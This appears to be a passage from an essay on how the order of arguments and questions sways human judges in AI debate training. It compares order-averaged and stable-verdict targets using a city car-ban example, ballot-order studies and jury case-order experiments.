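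Small steps offer some protection against brainwashing, but they don't remove the dependence on order. Suppose a judge who is undecided about the car ban plans to spend a week with families on a busy street and a week with shopkeepers, and is happy to start with either. After a week with the families, they care more about children's health and want to study air pollution next. After a week with the shopkeepers, they want to study small businesses instead. If studying each topic strengthens the interest that led to it, the judge could end up supporting or opposing the ban depending on whom they visited first, even though they approved every step.

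A single endpoint requires a further condition, which mathematicians call confluence. Whenever the judge would approve either of two next steps, further steps they would approve must be able to lead from both to the same view. If this always holds and reflection always ends, every route ends at the same view. The judge's approval of each step doesn't guarantee this condition. To meet it, a judge who visits the families first must still visit the shopkeepers, and must listen to them as fairly as the judge would have a week earlier.

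Christiano left this problem open. He wrote that the simple version of his heuristic stops helping once people have fixed the most obvious problems with their situation. They then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and different kinds could balance a person's conflicting desires differently.

The two routes could also be combined by letting each inform the other. Gloor imagines experiments in which copies of a person encounter the same authors in different orders and then write reports. But the person still has to read the reports in some order, just as judges who reconsider their verdicts must see one verdict first.

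Whether this matters is partly an empirical question. In the car-ban example, order shifts the first verdicts by 61 percentage points. Suppose the order in which judges review those verdicts shifts their next answers by 20 points, and another round of review reduces the shift to 7. At that rate, a few more rounds would make order almost irrelevant. If the shift instead stays at 20 points, more rounds of the same kind won't help. A trainer could find out which happens by randomising the order in every round.

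### What averages and stable verdicts stand for

If reflection has several endpoints, the order-averaged target may not match any of them. Suppose one route leads a judge to conclude that driving into the city centre should be free, and another that the charge should be high enough to keep almost everyone out, say $50 a day. The average is $25, which the judge would reject after either route, in the first case because it charges people unfairly for using public streets and in the second because it lets the rich go on polluting.

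Averaging can also produce contradictory answers to related questions. The table shows three possible endpoints for a judge who thinks only much cleaner air could justify the ban, and who would support it if it made the air much cleaner and was worth the cost.

| Route of reflection | Would the ban make the air much cleaner? | Would much cleaner air be worth the cost? | Should the city adopt the ban? |
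|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Average support for "yes" | 67% | 67% | 33% |

A system that learns to give the best-rewarded answer to each question would say that the ban would clean the air, that cleaner air would be worth the cost, and that the city should reject the ban. No route leads to all three answers, and this judge couldn't consistently hold them together.

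The stable-verdict target is closer to what Carlsmith thinks could survive disagreement between idealized selves. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if those versions disagree about much else. A stable verdict likewise records an answer that several routes lead to and leaves other questions open, much like Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice.

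Leaving the question of the car ban open may be accurate. Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" if the full facts about the person don't determine a unique set of values. He sees nothing wrong with this if the person understands the situation. But a trainer still has to decide how the system should answer people who ask about the ban, and on Carlsmith's view that decision is partly a choice about what to value.

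Agreement between two orders is also weak evidence that all acceptable routes agree. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict for a given order, but 5% of the possible orders of a long debate produce the opposite verdict from the rest. Two randomly chosen orders would still agree about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of orders produce the opposite verdict, a trainer would need 59 random orders to agree. Even then, the test would cover only the arguments the debaters made, and further reflection might turn up others.

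Testing more routes creates the opposite problem, since one strange route can prevent agreement. If the trainer includes the route on which the judge reads the egoist novel, the routes may agree on few verdicts about helping other people. The trainer therefore has to decide which routes are acceptable, and Carlsmith and Christiano both think such decisions involve value judgements.

### Averaging as fairness between the sides

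An average doesn't have to represent anyone's considered view if its purpose is to treat both sides fairly. Elections offer a precedent. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, argue for rotating the order of candidates' names across voters, because being listed first on the ballot gives a candidate an advantage.

In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen measured this advantage in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where the order of names varied by precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position. In seven of those contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin, so being listed first in every precinct could have decided the result.

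Rotating the order of candidates on a ballot stops position from favouring any one of them, and it requires no claim about how voters would choose on reflection. The order-averaged target likewise stops order from favouring supporters or opponents of the car ban, without any claim about which view people would hold on reflection.

Options that go first equally often don't always benefit equally. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 California local elections in which officials assigned the ballot order at random. All groups of candidates gained from being first, but non-white candidates gained more than white ones. In a debate with two sides, both must gain the same number of percentage points from going first, because one side's loss is the other's win. With three or more policies, the gains can differ, and averaging over orders would leave that difference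 in the reward.

The case for fairness is also weaker in debate training than in elections. An election has to fill an office, whereas a trainer can leave a question out. Candidates have a claim to equal treatment, but two copies of a language model have no obvious one. If a trainer owes anyone fairness, it is more plausibly the people who hold the opposing views and those who will receive the system's answers. Ballots are also simpler than debates, because arguments often depend on each other, while reading one candidate's name doesn't help a voter understand the next.

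### When one order is better than another

Suppose the opponents say that the ban "fails the displacement test", and only a later speech explains that displacement means traffic moving to nearby streets. By then, the judge may have already dismissed the objection. As in the earlier roadworks example, full invariance discards information about which verdict had the better basis.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports that, in Pennington and Hastie's research on juries, evidence was more persuasive in chronological or story order than in random order. This could be because people understood the evidence better in those orders, but a smooth story might also make weak evidence more convincing.

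A trainer could average only over orders in which each argument follows the ones it depends on, but this can bring the order bias back. Suppose the supporters make three claims and the opponents reply once to each. Of the 720 possible orders, 90 keep every reply after its claim, and all 90 open with the supporters and close with the opponents. If each side instead makes one claim and replies to the other side's claim, six orders keep every reply after its claim, and each side opens three of them and closes three.

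Carlsmith discusses a test that could help distinguish a useful order from a manipulative one. If a method of persuasion would work whatever its content, that counts against it. A position bonus fails this test because it helps whichever case comes first. The roadworks warning, by contrast, helps because it alerts a judge who reads it first to a flaw in the traffic figures.

To check this explanation, a trainer could replace the warning with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the supporters still gain as much from going first, the warning did not cause their advantage. Carlsmith points out that the test is incomplete, because some manipulative messages work through their particular content. The trainer should choose a test before seeing which side it favours.

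### The order of the questions

Judges who decide several debates also see the questions in some order. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* tested the effect of order with pairs of life-or-death legal cases. In the first of five experiments, 199 people imagined they were the judge in two cases. In each, a patient wanted to end his life in the hospital so that his organs could save two other people. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other had long-term depression.

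| Patient's condition | Granted when the case came first | Granted when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 62% (61 of 98) | 39% (39 of 101) |
| Depression | 21% (21 of 101) | 9% (9 of 98) |

Most people who saw the multiple sclerosis application first granted it, while most who saw it second refused it. Most refused the depression application in either position. The researchers therefore describe responses to the multiple sclerosis case as changeable and responses to the depression case as stable. Acceptability ratings support this description, as the rating for multiple sclerosis fell from 58 to 43 out of 100 when it came second. The rating for depression fell from 33 to 27, which could be due to chance.

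The order effects in the two cases look more alike when measured in odds, since coming second cut the odds of granting either application by just over 60%. The depression case may have looked stable partly because most people already opposed granting that application, which left fewer verdicts for the order to change. A trainer who sees the same majority in both orders therefore can't conclude that order had little influence.

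Two further experiments used a murder trial after a shipwreck. In one version, the captain and mate kill a sleeping apprentice for food. In the other, the crew draw lots and the captain loses. In the third experiment, 71% of participants who saw only the apprentice case convicted the killers, compared with 92% of those who had already judged the lottery case.

People became harsher towards these killers after a case they judged more leniently, so a wish to be consistent with their previous verdict can't explain the change. People may just become stricter after their first case. In both experiments that swapped two cases, participants were harsher on whichever case came second, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

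Participants might also have learned from the lottery case that the crew could have chosen a victim more fairly, which would make their later verdicts better informed. But when a prosecutor simply pointed out this alternative, the conviction rate was 75%, not clearly different from 71%. In another experiment, the prosecutor told the true story of a shipwrecked crew who drew lots, and the conviction rate was 68%, compared with 63% without the story.

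Some participants did grasp the story's point. When the researchers asked what the killers could have done differently, 37% of those who heard the story mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of the others. Missing information therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole order effect, although people may feel the point more strongly when they decide a case than when they hear about it.

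Most participants would probably not want their verdict to depend on the previous case. In the second experiment, 88% said that each case should be decided on its own merits, and 61% believed that the first case hadn't influenced them.

Swapping the speeches within each debate doesn't change the order of the questions. Randomising that order too would stop the same questions from always coming first, but the average across orders could still be misleading. Support for the multiple sclerosis application averages about 50% across the two orders, compared with 62% among people who had seen no other case.

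Giving each judge only one question avoids the problem but requires more judges. It also rules out comparisons that some judges might find useful, such as whether the two patients' illnesses justify different treatment. A trainer who wants that comparison could have judges read both cases before deciding either, and could randomise both the reading order and the order of decisions.
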